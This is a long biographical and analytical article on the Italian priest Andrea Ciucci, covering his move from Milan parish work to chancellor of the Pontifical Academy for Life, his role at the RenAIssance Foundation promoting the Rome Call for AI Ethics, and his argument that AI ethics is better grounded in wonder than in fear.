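# Fr. Andrea Ciucci: his career, his work on the Rome Call for AI Ethics and his views on AI

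## From parish work in Milan to chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life

Andrea Roberto Ciucci is an Italian Catholic priest, born in Milan on 5 February 1967. He has been chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academic body for questions about human life, medicine and technology, since 10 April 2026. He is also secretary general of the RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican non-profit that promotes the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles on AI. He teaches in Rome at the Pontifical Theological Institute "John Paul II", a graduate school for the study of marriage and the family.

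Pope John Paul II founded the Academy in February 1994 to study the main problems of biomedicine and law, and to inform and train people about them, according to the founding document quoted in The New Daily Compass' *Paglia lascerà anche la Pontificia accademia per la vita*. The pope chooses its members. Its first president was the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, and for most of its history it dealt with subjects such as abortion, embryo research and the care of the dying.

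The Academy works alongside the Roman Curia, the offices through which the pope governs the Catholic Church. It is linked to the Dicastery for the Laity, Family and Life (a dicastery is a large Curia department, roughly equivalent to a ministry), but its own work is study and advice. Its president and chancellor run it from offices on Via della Conciliazione, the avenue leading to St Peter's Square.

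### Milan

The Holy See Press Office (2026) released a one-paragraph curriculum vitae of Ciucci on the day of his appointment. It begins with his time as a priest of the archdiocese of Milan, where he was a parish vicar (an assistant to the priest in charge) and coordinated the youth ministry team for the city's historic centre. In 2004, the year he turned thirty-seven, he took a degree in philosophy at the University of Milan, a state university.

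According to the author note in a cookbook of the saints he wrote with Paolo Sartor, Ciucci had spent twenty years educating children and young people and training catechists, the mostly lay volunteers who teach the faith in parishes. He had also coordinated the diocese's trial of a new programme of Christian initiation for children aged seven to eleven. Christian initiation is the path that leads a child through baptism, confirmation and first communion. Sartor worked on the same subject in Milan and sat on an advisory board of the Italian bishops' catechetical office.

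Most of the titles in that note are teaching aids. Ciucci and three colleagues edited an edition of the four gospels for reading in groups (2008). He wrote a Way of the Cross for children with Sartor (2009), and in 2011 he published *Le parole che voglio sentire* ("The words I want to hear") under his own name. The first of the food books, Sartor and Ciucci's *A tavola con Abramo le ricette della Bibbia* (2011), collects sixty recipes in twenty chapters. The Bible describes a few of these dishes precisely and only mentions others, and the two priests took the rest from the cooking of the ancient Near East. The publisher, San Paolo, reissued the book as *A tavola con Abramo. La cucina della Bibbia* (2021). According to the new edition's blurb, the two had tested every recipe.

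The saints' cookbook, also with sixty recipes, appeared in Portugal as *Na cozinha com os santos*, with a preface by the Italian chef Gianfranco Vissani. The recipes range from a soup of St Hilarion the hermit to the cream cake that John Paul II ate as a boy. They include the onion soup of Riccardo Pampuri, a country doctor near Milan who often treated his patients for free. In the introduction, Sartor and Ciucci describe food as a gift that people ought to share, above all with the poor. They explain that the saints fasted because food is not the highest good, though it is not an evil to avoid. The book is popular religious writing, and Ciucci had spent his working life explaining things to non-specialists.

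He continued this work after moving to Rome. The table of contents of the Ufficio Catechistico Nazionale's *Notiziario n.10 annale 2017* (2020) lists "Don Andrea Ciucci (Milano)" as introducing the group work at a seminar on Christian initiation on 16 February 2017, when he had been at the Academy for some months. Sartor gave one of the main reports that day.

### From the Council for the Family to the Academy

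Ciucci entered Vatican service in 2012 at the Pontifical Council for the Family, then the Curia's office for the pastoral care of families. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, until then bishop of Terni, became its president the same year. In 2016 Pope Francis closed the Council and moved its work to the new Dicastery for the Laity, Family and Life. Vatican Radio (2016) reported on 17 August that Francis had appointed Paglia president of the Academy for Life and also grand chancellor of the John Paul II Institute. Ciucci joined the Academy's staff that year, and he now teaches at the Institute.

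Ciucci and Paglia overlapped at three institutions. The archbishop may well have taken Ciucci with him as a trusted assistant when the Council closed, but the only evidence is that the dates match. The Holy See's curriculum vitae for Ciucci does not mention Paglia, and the Council's staff would have had to find other posts anyway.

The Italian and English texts of the 2026 announcement differ on Ciucci's title at the Academy. The Italian calls him *Coordinatore di Segreteria*, coordinator of the secretariat, in both the notice of appointment and the curriculum below it. The English version, in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026), has "coordinator of the Secretariat" in the notice but "secretary-general" in the curriculum. This is probably a translator's slip, since the Italian reserves *Segretario Generale* for his post at the RenAIssance Foundation, so the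 Italian title is the one to follow. The English title makes him look more senior, because a secretary-general would normally rank among the heads of an institution, while Ciucci held a staff post for ten years under a president and a chancellor.

In 2017 he received a doctorate in the philosophy of religions from the Pontifical Athenaeum of Sant'Anselmo, the Benedictine university in Rome. Both degrees listed in his CV are in philosophy, a less common background at the Academy than medicine or moral theology.

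### The Academy under Paglia

Ciucci arrived during a dispute over changes at the Academy. It received new statutes in 2016, the terms of its existing members ended, and Francis appointed a new membership, which held its first general assembly on 5–7 October 2017. Some of the appointments caused immediate argument. *Paglia e il nuovo modo di essere pro-life* (2017), an article in the conservative Catholic daily La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, complained of a break with the past and described Paglia's new idea of being pro-life as much less concerned with fundamental ethical demands.

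The objection lasted throughout his presidency. According to a 2025 news report reposted by Fully Catholic, the critics held that the Academy had drifted from John Paul II's purpose of defending the sanctity of life, and had made room for secular arguments and for arguments at odds with Catholic teaching. They believed the Academy had lost its credibility as a pro-life institution because of this and the change of statutes.

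Paglia answered that he was widening the pro-life cause. At the press conference before the October assembly, he said the changes would bring the Academy into line with a new paradigm of what being pro-life means. A few weeks earlier, when the reorganisation of the John Paul II Institute had alarmed many American pro-life Catholics, he had told the journalist John Allen that the pope was not retreating from the cause but "doubling down" on it, a phrase used in the headline of Allen's *Paglia* (2017).

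Nine years later, in retirement, Paglia conceded more in a June 2026 interview, reported in Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Paglia criticizes pontifical academy, JPII Institute before his leadership*. He said one emphasis of his work was rethinking the concept of nature. Much Catholic moral teaching rests on natural law, the idea that reason can find in human nature moral principles that hold for everyone at all times. Paglia wanted to understand nature historically, and he accepted that this undermined the older picture of fixed principles. He said his opponents had understood well that "a very profound reform was at stake".

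So the two sides of the 2017 argument now agree that the change was deep, but still disagree about whether it was good. Robert Barron, an American bishop, replied that a coherent morality needs absolute norms and that Paglia and his colleagues had been trying to get rid of them. Livio Melina, who led the John Paul II Institute until 2016, called Paglia's criticism of the old Institute ideological and superficial, and said it never engaged with the scholarship done there. Chapp (2026), in *Archbishop Paglia's 'Paradigm Shift' in Moral Theology Comes Into Focus*, also complained that Paglia had dismissed the Institute's theologians without proper academic process and hired others who shared his approach.

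All of them are criticizing Paglia, mostly for what he did at the Institute, where the dispute was over sexual and family ethics. It is less clear how far their criticism applies to the Academy, and it would be unfair to treat it as a judgment on a member of the Academy's staff. But it does explain why conservative Catholics would view a new chancellor who had long served under Paglia with some suspicion.

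The other large change of those years was the turn towards technology, which both Pope Francis and Paglia initiated. On the first day of the October 2017 assembly, Francis told the new members that their advice could not stop at particular ethical or legal conflicts. It also had to address the theory and practice of science and technology as a whole, in relation to human life and its meaning. Pope Francis (2019) repeated the passage in a letter to the Academy dated 6 January 2019, by which time it was close to a standing instruction.

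If the Academy's subject is any technology that changes how people live, and not only medical technology, then it includes computing and therefore AI. Early in 2020 Paglia told the Italian site OFCS that the Academy was drafting a "Call for Ethics", which became the Rome Call, and would share it with Microsoft and IBM at an event on 28 February. A year later the pope added members who knew the field. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021) lists Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who taught moral theology and neuroethics at the Gregorian University in Rome, and the engineer Maria Chiara Carrozza. It also lists Walter Ricciardi, a professor of public health, so medicine was still part of the Academy's work.

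### The vacant chancellorship

Paglia turned eighty on 21 April 2025, the day Pope Francis died. He had offered his resignation at seventy-five, as canon law requires of bishops, but told Catholic News Service (2025) that Francis had asked him to stay until eighty, so his departure was an ordinary retirement. The new pope, Leo XIV, chose Paglia's successor in one of his early appointments.

Aleteia's *Msgr. Renzo Pegoraro, new president of Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025) reported on 27 May that Leo had chosen the Academy's chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro, as its new president. Pegoraro took a medical degree at Padua in 1985, before he entered the seminary, and then specialised in bioethics and taught it. From 2010 to 2013 he was president of the European Association of Centres for Medical Ethics. He had been chancellor since 2011, five years before Paglia arrived, and then worked closely with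 Paglia throughout. His appointment was not the clean break that critics had hoped for, but it gave the Academy a president who was a physician and an expert in its original subject.

In March 2026 Leo also named Pegoraro a bishop. In the Diocesi di Padova's *Messaggio elezione a vescovo* (2026), Pegoraro thanked the pope for his confidence and his attention to the Academy. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, ordained him at a shrine in Padua on 21 June. Pegoraro had looked after people with disabilities there as a seminarian, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin ordains Pontifical Academy for Life’s president to the episcopate*.

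Pegoraro's promotion left the chancellorship vacant for about eleven months, until Leo appointed Ciucci on 10 April 2026. Going by the dates in GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy for Life* (2026), the post had also been vacant for fourteen months before Pegoraro took it up in September 2011, so the length of the gap is not a sign of trouble. The same list shows only two earlier chancellors, Ignacio Carrasco de Paula and Pegoraro, and both went straight from that office to the presidency. Two cases are too few to predict that Ciucci will do the same, and Pegoraro, born in 1959, may remain president for many years.

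The chancellor is the Academy's second officer. According to the statutes, which Brockhaus quotes in *Pope Leo names Father Andrea Ciucci chancellor of Pontifical Academy for Life*, the chancellor helps the president direct and administer the Academy and may represent it on the president's behalf. Ciucci can therefore speak publicly for the Academy, which a coordinator of the secretariat had no formal right to do. The president retains authority, and the statutes do not give the chancellor power to set his own policy.

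One of his first prominent statements as chancellor was about assisted suicide and euthanasia rather than AI. In July 2026 the French National Assembly gave final approval to a law that permits both in certain cases, and Vatican News interviewed Ciucci about it. According to InfoVaticana's *La Pontificia Academia para la Vida alerta de la «cultura del descarte»* (2026), he backed the French bishops, who had condemned the law, and said that brothers cannot take the lives of other brothers. He asked people to take a sick person's request to die very seriously and to look at the medical and social circumstances behind it. His main worry was loneliness. He argued that if dignity comes down to an individual's power to decide about his or her own death, the ties between people weaken, and the poor and vulnerable are the most exposed. He recommended palliative care and personal company for the dying.

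In the interview, Ciucci rejected euthanasia without qualification, which gave critics of the Paglia years nothing to object to on the substance. His way of arguing was closer to Paglia's. He spoke more of fraternity and social conditions than of moral law, regretted that the debate so often shrinks to ideological positions, and asked for enough time and wisdom to reach a broad consensus in society. A Catholic who wants to put absolute norms first would have argued differently. Ciucci also said that technology has changed the circumstances in which people are born and die, the same point on which Francis had connected the Academy's old subject to its new one.

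It is harder to tell how large a part AI will play in the Academy's work under Pegoraro and Ciucci. The Catholic Herald's *Pope names Milan-born priest to senior role at Pontifical Academy for Life* (2026) interpreted the appointment as a sign of continued interest in emerging technologies, particularly AI. Ciucci's background makes that interpretation reasonable, though his ten years in the office would be enough to explain the promotion. The next general assembly, in 2027, will be on mental suffering.

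On 12 May 2026, a month after Ciucci's appointment, Leo set up a commission on AI that draws on several departments of the Curia. He entrusted it at first to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with poverty, migration and peace. SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate move to prevent any single Vatican circle from being in charge of AI, and to treat it as a matter of work, inequality and peace as well as of bioethics and dialogue with the big technology companies. The last two describe the Academy's approach fairly exactly. If that interpretation is right, Ciucci took the Academy's second-highest office just as the pope was spreading responsibility for AI more widely across the Vatican.

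## Running the RenAIssance Foundation and spreading the Rome Call

Ciucci's formal role in AI is at the RenAIssance Foundation, which exists largely to win supporters for the Rome Call. The Academy published the Call more than a year before the Foundation was created.

### What the Rome Call asks for

Ciucci writes in *Il dialogo interreligioso alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) that the Call came at the end of two years of work at the Academy on technology, ethics and human life. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who is now the Foundation's scientific director, dated the Vatican's contacts with the industry further back, to 2016 or 2017, in an interview with Shane Tews, *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also described a private audience in 2019 at which a technology executive took out a speech by Pope Francis on young people and digital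 technology, with passages highlighted. The executive told the pope "we are scared too" and suggested doing something together.

Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists the five people who signed the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020. Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft and John Kelly III for IBM. The other two were Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) quoted Smith as saying that the signature affirmed Microsoft's commitment to develop and deploy AI "with a clear focus on ethical issues".

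The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has an introduction and three parts, on ethics, education and rights. The ethics part starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the document never mentions God or scripture. Under the Call, technology counts as progress only if it includes everyone, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. The Call also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The FAO probably influenced a line about sustainable food systems.

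The education part calls for school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, and for elderly people to keep access to offline services. Ciucci's article uses the Italian word *diritto* for the third part. The word can mean either law or a right, and the part covers both. Its most concrete idea is a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn both the logic behind an algorithm's decision and the algorithm's purpose. It also encourages new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

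This part ends with algorethics (the English text writes "algor-ethics"), which means bringing ethical principles into a system from the start of its design. Six principles define it. For a developer they come to roughly this:

| Principle | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Build systems whose workings someone can, in principle, explain |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all people, so that everyone can benefit |
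| Responsibility | Design and deploy AI responsibly and openly |
| Impartiality | Avoid creating bias or acting on it |
| Reliability | Make sure that the system works dependably |
| Security and privacy | Keep the system secure and respect users' privacy |

These principles are broad. The principle of reliability requires only that AI systems be able to work reliably, and sets no threshold. *The call*, on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, restates some of the principles in stronger terms. Systems must be "understandable to all", and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. A company could meet the 2020 wording on transparency by explaining its model to a specialist, but an explanation that everybody understands is far harder to provide.

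The text also predates the spread of chatbots. Benanti presented a supplement on generative AI, the Hiroshima Addendum, in July 2024. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the addendum treats governing generative AI as a continuing process that needs sustained commitment from everyone involved.

### A voluntary promise

Organisations can sign the Call through its website, and individuals can endorse it. The Foundation states that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, but the Call does not set up a body to check on them, require reports or impose penalties. The Foundation's mission statement covers signatures, discussion, shared responsibility and research, but not audits.

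On the day of the signing, Fortune (2020) wrote that critics might find the Call vague, impractical and unenforceable. It added that Google, Amazon and Facebook had not signed. Microsoft and IBM already belonged with those three to the Partnership on AI, an industry body with its own principles, which some critics had accused of using its influence to weaken government regulation. A company that signs an ethical charter may improve its reputation with little effort, and perhaps gain an argument against stricter laws.

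In Italy, Palmieri (2024) described a harsher version in *Perché alla Chiesa interessa l'intelligenza artificiale* and then rejected it. In this version, the Church's appeals are a "useless sermon" with no effect on companies competing with billions of dollars.

Benanti told Tews that the Call is "like a cultural movement", and that it will have succeeded when nobody needs it any longer. He added that making it operational is a very different task. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a contract, since a common vocabulary can influence what engineers and regulators ask for even if nobody enforces it. But it also makes the Call hard to evaluate, because a cultural movement has no obvious point at which it has failed, and a company can belong to one without changing any of its products.

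There is little evidence that the Call has changed what companies do. Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, sees a direct connection between the Call and corporate codes such as IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency and Google's AI principles. But both companies had such principles by 2018, so any early influence ran from the industry to the Call. Commercial pressure may matter more. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, said in Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) that clients increasingly want assurances about bias, discrimination and privacy. That gives a firm a reason to keep its promise, though it would have the same reason to act without the Call.

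Santoro also adopts Marco Ventura's description of the Call as a peculiar kind of concordat with the digital multinationals. A concordat is a treaty between the Holy See and a state, so the comparison conveys how unusual it was for a Vatican body to negotiate principles with companies. Unlike a concordat, though, the Call binds neither party. Santoro quotes another scholar, Antonio Fuccillo, who considers legislation desirable but thinks the industry's self-regulation is more effective. The Call describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and doesn't rank self-regulation above it, so its sponsors can reasonably deny that they offered the Call as a substitute for law.

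Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told an Academy meeting on 30 October that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. He said that institutions are now needed to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability. The Rome Call supplies the principles but none of those institutions. Leo therefore concedes much of the objection, though his position leaves the Call useful as a first step.

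### The Foundation and its officers

Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021 at Paglia's proposal, according to its own page. It has public juridical personality in canon law, meaning that Church authority created it and it acts in the Church's name within its field. It is also an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, a body that carries out part of the Academy's work, and appears on Vatican City's register of non-profit organisations. The Holy See Press Office (2024) says the Foundation has its seat at the Academy.

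The RenAIssance Foundation's statutory aims are to promote ethical reflection on AI, to work with states, universities and companies that will spread the Call, and to raise money for both. It asks the public for donations. Its *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, describes events and research but gives no figures for income or spending, an awkward omission for a body that asks for transparency. The report does not show whether the companies that sign the Call also help to fund it.

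The report also describes a small Study Centre. Its first paper, by Simona Bonini Baldini, dealt with AI in managing migration. For the second part, the centre planned to interview institutions including Germany's federal migration office and AlgorithmWatch, which examines automated decision-making.

In March 2025, the staff page listed five people. Paglia, who signed the Call and proposed the Foundation, was its first president. Benanti, an engineer before he joined his order in 1999, is the intellectual lead. The mission report calls him one of the Call's main proponents, and in October 2023 the UN secretary-general appointed him to an advisory body on AI. Below them are Ciucci, project manager Davide De Persis, and Elisabetta Curzel, who handles communication.

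The page gives Ciucci's title as "Secretariat coordinator". But in January 2024, in an account of a conference the month before, Palmieri called him the Foundation's secretary general, and Christian Today used the same title that July. Unless both made the same mistake, he had become secretary general by January 2024. The page may have been out of date or have carried over his almost identical title from the Academy. The Foundation has not announced when he took the post.

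Pegoraro now presides over the Foundation as well as the Academy, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Ciucci works under the same man in both jobs, as he did in Paglia's time. Judging by his title, he probably manages the organisation while Benanti develops its ideas. No account of the Call's origins credits Ciucci with writing it.

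As part of his work, Ciucci represents the Foundation among people who do not expect to meet a priest. He told Christian Today that developers often ask what he is doing at conferences on algorithms. Rossi once approached him at AI for Good, an annual conference in Geneva, to ask the same question.

### Universities and religions sign

The Foundation first recruited widely among universities. In October 2022 the Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana held a summit at the university for more than 130 people from 40 institutions, and eight universities signed the Rome Call. A group of Latin American university heads signed in September 2023, after meeting the pope. By early 2026, Ciucci counted more than 200 universities and several dozen digital companies among the signatories.

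The signings by religious leaders drew more attention. On 10 January 2023 Paglia signed at the Vatican with Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah. Al Mahfoudh represented Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Islamic organisation in the United Arab Emirates. Ciucci names Abdallah bin Bayyah as the signatory, but the RenAIssance Foundation's report shows that Al Mahfoudh signed in his place.

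The network company Cisco joined the Rome Call on 24 April 2024. Six days later Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed it in Rome for the Church of England (Vatican News, 2024).

Ciucci explains that the Call's website is deliberately not a Vatican one, to show that the document comes from an academic institution and not from the Holy See. He considers this decisive for these signings, because it let the Academy invite leaders of other religions to join an open text rather than sign a Catholic one. According to Benanti, the organisers likewise chose "Rome" over "Vatican" for the name because they wanted a non-denominational text, and they held the first ceremony on the Italian side of the border.

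The separation is limited, because the Foundation behind the website is a Vatican body and the Holy See's own site also hosts the text of the Call. Even Benanti told Tews that the Catholic Church signed first. Still, the secular wording gives some support to the claim of openness, since a rabbi or an imam can sign the text without accepting any Catholic doctrine.

The largest signing took place in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park, during an event on 9–10 July 2024 that the Academy organised with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Ciucci attended and helped to coordinate the event, according to Christian Today, which misnames him Paolo. He said that bringing Jewish and Muslim representatives together had been difficult. He joked that religions that discuss theology "will never get out of it alive", but said they can work together for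 the good of humanity.

Accounts of the event give different totals. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. The sixteen leaders who signed came from eleven religions, so some religions had more than one signatory. Benanti said 21 religions in his interview with Tews, but the official release does not support that figure, and it is probably a slip.

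The release names seven of the eleven religions: Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. The version from Religions for Peace Japan adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. The eleventh is presumably among the "many other" faiths that both versions mention without naming.

Both versions of the release also state that the Call represents most people on the planet, because 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition. This inference is weak, since no single leader can sign for all Buddhists or all Hindus, and few of these believers are likely to have heard of the document. Ciucci is more careful in his abstract, where he credits the cooperation to the religions "or at least some of their leaders".

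### The work in 2025 and 2026

Two more large technology companies have signed since Hiroshima. The chip designer Qualcomm joined in June 2025, and Sabastian Niles signed for the software company Salesforce at the Academy on 27 October. In its announcement that day, the Academy listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as large technology companies that had signed earlier. It would surely have mentioned Google or Amazon if either had joined. The newest supporters listed by the RenAIssance Foundation are mostly small organisations, including a girls' school in Dallas and, in January 2026, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya.

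The RenAIssance Foundation has recently worked more on partnerships. On 14 March 2026 in Rome, Ciucci presented an agreement with the University for Peace, a United Nations-mandated institution. The foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) reports that the agreement took effect on 1 February and runs for three years. It provides for joint postgraduate teaching, conferences, staff and student exchanges, and publications, and separate addenda will settle the details of each programme. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between cultures and religions.

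In his speech, he argued that peace now depends on how people build technology as well as on diplomacy, politics and law. He called for places where institutions, universities, religious communities and technology companies "can truly engage with one another". The Foundation's report likewise presents the Call as a method of dialogue as well as a statement of principles. The agreement fits that description better than most of the signings do, because it commits two institutions to particular kinds of work for a fixed period.

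The University for Peace also joined the Academy and the Pontifical Lateran University in inviting papers for AI4Peace 2026. The symposium opened in Rome on 21 September with a short message from the pope. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* that it was due to close with the founding of a permanent association.

Benanti has so far handled joint work with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI* (2026) announced that a UNESCO business council would host an online discussion on 2 September in collaboration with the Rome Call. Participants were to discuss how to design AI agents, which act with some autonomy, so that they respect different cultures and forms of knowledge. Universal Music Group, the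 recruitment company Adecco and Wikimedia Brazil were also due to take part.

The six principles still circulate among the Call's partners. Religions for Peace (2026) reproduced them in a June discussion paper and credited the Academy. A cultural movement would hope for this sort of spread, although the organisation was not a new audience, since its Japanese branch had helped to run the Hiroshima event.

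Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) reports that Pegoraro and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah discussed closer cooperation at the Vatican in the same month. On 16 November, the Academy and the Forum signed a memorandum on AI ethics in Abu Dhabi. The RenAIssance Foundation announced it as a new partnership, but while Paglia was still president, Asharq Al-Awsat had reported an earlier memorandum between the two bodies on ethical issues in research and development.

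## Ciucci's case for an ethics of AI that starts from wonder

Much of the Foundation's work is persuasion, and Ciucci thinks that people who turn to ethics because AI frightens them will sooner or later drop it. He thinks an ethics of AI does better to begin with wonder at what the technology makes possible. He argues this most fully in the closing pages of his 2026 article on dialogue between religions in *Cuestiones Teológicas*, a theology journal from Medellín, Colombia. Three sections of the article update a 2024 article he wrote for *La Società*, an Italian journal of Catholic social teaching. In 2024 he also contributed to a book of commentaries on Pope Francis's message about AI for World Communications Day. The other contributors included Benanti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, according to Avvenire (2024).

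### Fear and wonder

Ciucci opens the 2026 article by observing that AI has brought the word "ethics" back into general use among companies, politicians and professional bodies, and in everyday conversation. In other fields of research, he writes, ethics has mostly shrunk to a debate inside ethics committees, where they exist at all. He welcomes the new interest but distrusts one of its causes. It often comes from fear of uncontrollable or destructive outcomes, which leads people to call for ethics to defend humanity. He accepts that fear may work in the short term, but his argument concerns what happens later.

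People who turn to ethics out of fear treat it as an emergency remedy. This implies that justice matters less in quiet times, or that it comes about then without effort. Interest in ethics then rises and falls with alarm. After several years without an AI disaster, for example, people could stop listening to warnings, even if careless or biased systems had been doing harm the whole time.

Fear also tends to produce an ethics of containment. Ciucci notes that "guardrail" has become a common word in discussions of AI, and he says that rules and limits are necessary. But it bothers him that people accept an ethics of containment like bitter medicine, to avoid something worse, and put up with its rules only until they can get rid of them. For instance, a company that sees a safety test purely as an obstacle has an incentive to pass it as cheaply as possible, and to lobby against it once the public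 has lost interest.

Ciucci's alternative begins with wonder, though not naive wonder, at the potential of these inventions. Guardrails keep a car from going off the edge, he says, but the driver first needs a road and somewhere to go. An ethics that starts from wonder is concerned with the good that people want from the technology, and it is part of the work all the time, not only in a crisis. He ends by returning to medicine, saying that ethics is for sick people who want to avoid harm, but even more for healthy people who are looking for the good of everyone.

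Ciucci's argument makes one claim about motivation and another about direction. The claim about motivation is a prediction about how people behave, and he offers no evidence for it. He does not describe a case in which people abandoned rules they had adopted out of fear, or in which wonder kept anyone to a rule that cost them money. The prediction could well be wrong, because habits of caution can outlast the fear that started them.

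The claim about direction is stronger because it doesn't depend on psychology. Even if everyone obeyed every prohibition, a hospital or a government would still have to decide what it wanted AI for. Leo XIV made a similar point in October 2026, when he told the Academy's meeting that the decisive question is what AI should serve.

It is less clear how wonder leads to duty. In the article, the link is religious, because AI is a gift of God and a gift of this size brings responsibility. Francis had already called digital technologies a gift of God in his 2020 speech on the Rome Call. A reader who does not believe in God can share the wonder but will need another reason to accept the responsibility.

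### The speeches in Rome and Hiroshima

Ciucci says the world's religions share this outlook, and cites as evidence what their leaders said when they signed the Rome Call in Rome in January 2023 and in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Hiroshima organisers did not publish the proceedings, so he quotes from the video recording.

He finds that the speakers agree that AI has great potential and great risks, and that nearly all of them think well of science. Rabbi Weisz said in Rome that Jewish ethics allow "a permissive and positive attitude to scientific innovation", because part of people's purpose is to improve the world God entrusted to them. The speech for Sheikh bin Bayyah described religion as a stimulus to innovation, not an obstacle. In Hiroshima, the Hindu representative, Acharya Shrivatsa Goswami, called AI a great opportunity for humanity to grow and unite. Mohinder Singh, a Sikh leader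 from Birmingham, England, said that technological innovation is a gift of God that deserves deep gratitude.

All of them also treat ethics as the way to steer the technology. Ciucci points out that they took more care to name the goods they wanted to protect, such as peace, human dignity and the climate, than to list dangers. This is his best evidence, since a person who begins from fear would presumably take more care over the dangers.

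Ciucci also admires how the religious leaders at the Hiroshima event worked together. Their closing appeal invokes the Golden Rule, that people should seek for others what they seek for themselves. The leaders did not first try to agree on fundamental principles. Ciucci calls requiring such agreement a trap, because it sounds reasonable but in practice stops people from cooperating even on particular points. He contrasts the leaders' cooperation with the common picture of religions as forces that drive civilisations into conflict.

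The speeches only partly support his case. The leaders welcome science and want ethics to guide AI, but in the passages he quotes, only Singh's gratitude comes close to wonder and nobody contrasts wonder with fear. That contrast is mostly Ciucci's own interpretation. Yoshiharu Tomatsu, president of Religions for Peace Japan, said that AI could help efforts for justice and respect or "greatly undermine them". David Rutstein, speaking for the Bahá'í faith, warned that science without the limits of religion can produce destruction, which sounds more like a case for guardrails.

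The choice of speakers matters too. The Academy invited them, and they had come to sign a text it had promoted. A signing is not an occasion for dissent. Ciucci is open about some of this. He admits that the Holy See was behind nearly all the interreligious events on AI, and that this may surprise or even worry people. He mentions the Anabaptist scholar Lisa Schirch, who is more critical, and says that a summit in Rome in October 2025 was more defensive in tone.

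He also looks at what followed in Britain. Nine experts from different religions gave interviews for a podcast from the Templeton foundation, and he describes their mood as informed optimism. In the summer of 2025, representatives of the three monotheistic religions discussed how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, affect religions that depend on the spoken and written word, a subject that had not come up at the signing ceremonies. They asked how to preserve the embodied quality of human speech and how believers should now look for truth. Ciucci says that AI is prompting the religions to rethink some of their essential practices. This idea is more interesting than the general approval of science in the ceremonial speeches, and it gives religious leaders a reason to study AI other than regulating it.

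### Technology as a human way of living

Ciucci set out the premises of this argument in a short talk in Rome on 28 April 2025, at a conference of the Italian bishops' service for people with disabilities. In *Scienza, tecnologia ed etica*, Ciucci (2025) summed up AI for his audience as "wow, wow, wow". He left the next speakers to describe how it could help disabled people, and said that his optimism did not come from weighing costs against benefits.

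Ciucci thinks people fear AI largely because they see it as a competitor that may take their jobs and even intelligence, the one thing they believed was theirs alone. He responds that technology is the way people inhabit the world, not something separate from them.

His first example is food, which he introduced as typical of him, and he has written several cookbooks. He said that the natural food everyone now wants does not exist, and that the only people who ever ate it were gatherers picking berries. Once there is a pot, a fire and a little farming, he argued, technology stands between people and what they eat. He took the second example, language, from Benanti. People live in the world through language, which consists of words, letters, alphabets and vocabularies, and Ciucci counts all of these as technology.

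He concludes that people are responsible for technology because it belongs to them. This links wonder to duty in secular terms, which the later article does not do. People are responsible for AI because they make it and live by it, whether or not they also regard it as a gift from God.

If cooking and writing count as technology, it makes little sense to be against technology in general. But people who worry about AI usually have in mind things a cooking pot does not do, such as drafting letters or choosing between job applicants, and these examples don't address those worries.

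### The word "intelligence"

Ciucci blames part of the rivalry on the name "artificial intelligence". He discussed the name in *Note of the Holy See on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR about *Antiqua et nova*, the January 2025 note in which the Vatican's doctrine department and its culture and education department compared artificial and human intelligence. He said he had always thought "intelligence" was the wrong word. When people hear it, they start to ask whether the machine is like them or different from them. Three months later, at the disability conference, he called the choice of word a spectacular mistake.

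He drew from the note two features of human intelligence that machines lack. The first is a body, which a human mind needs, along with a brain, to work. Digital systems have no part in bodily life, however sophisticated they become. The second is relationships, in which human intelligence is born and develops. He said this has practical consequences, because beings whose minds depend on others have a responsibility for the common good and the planet they share.

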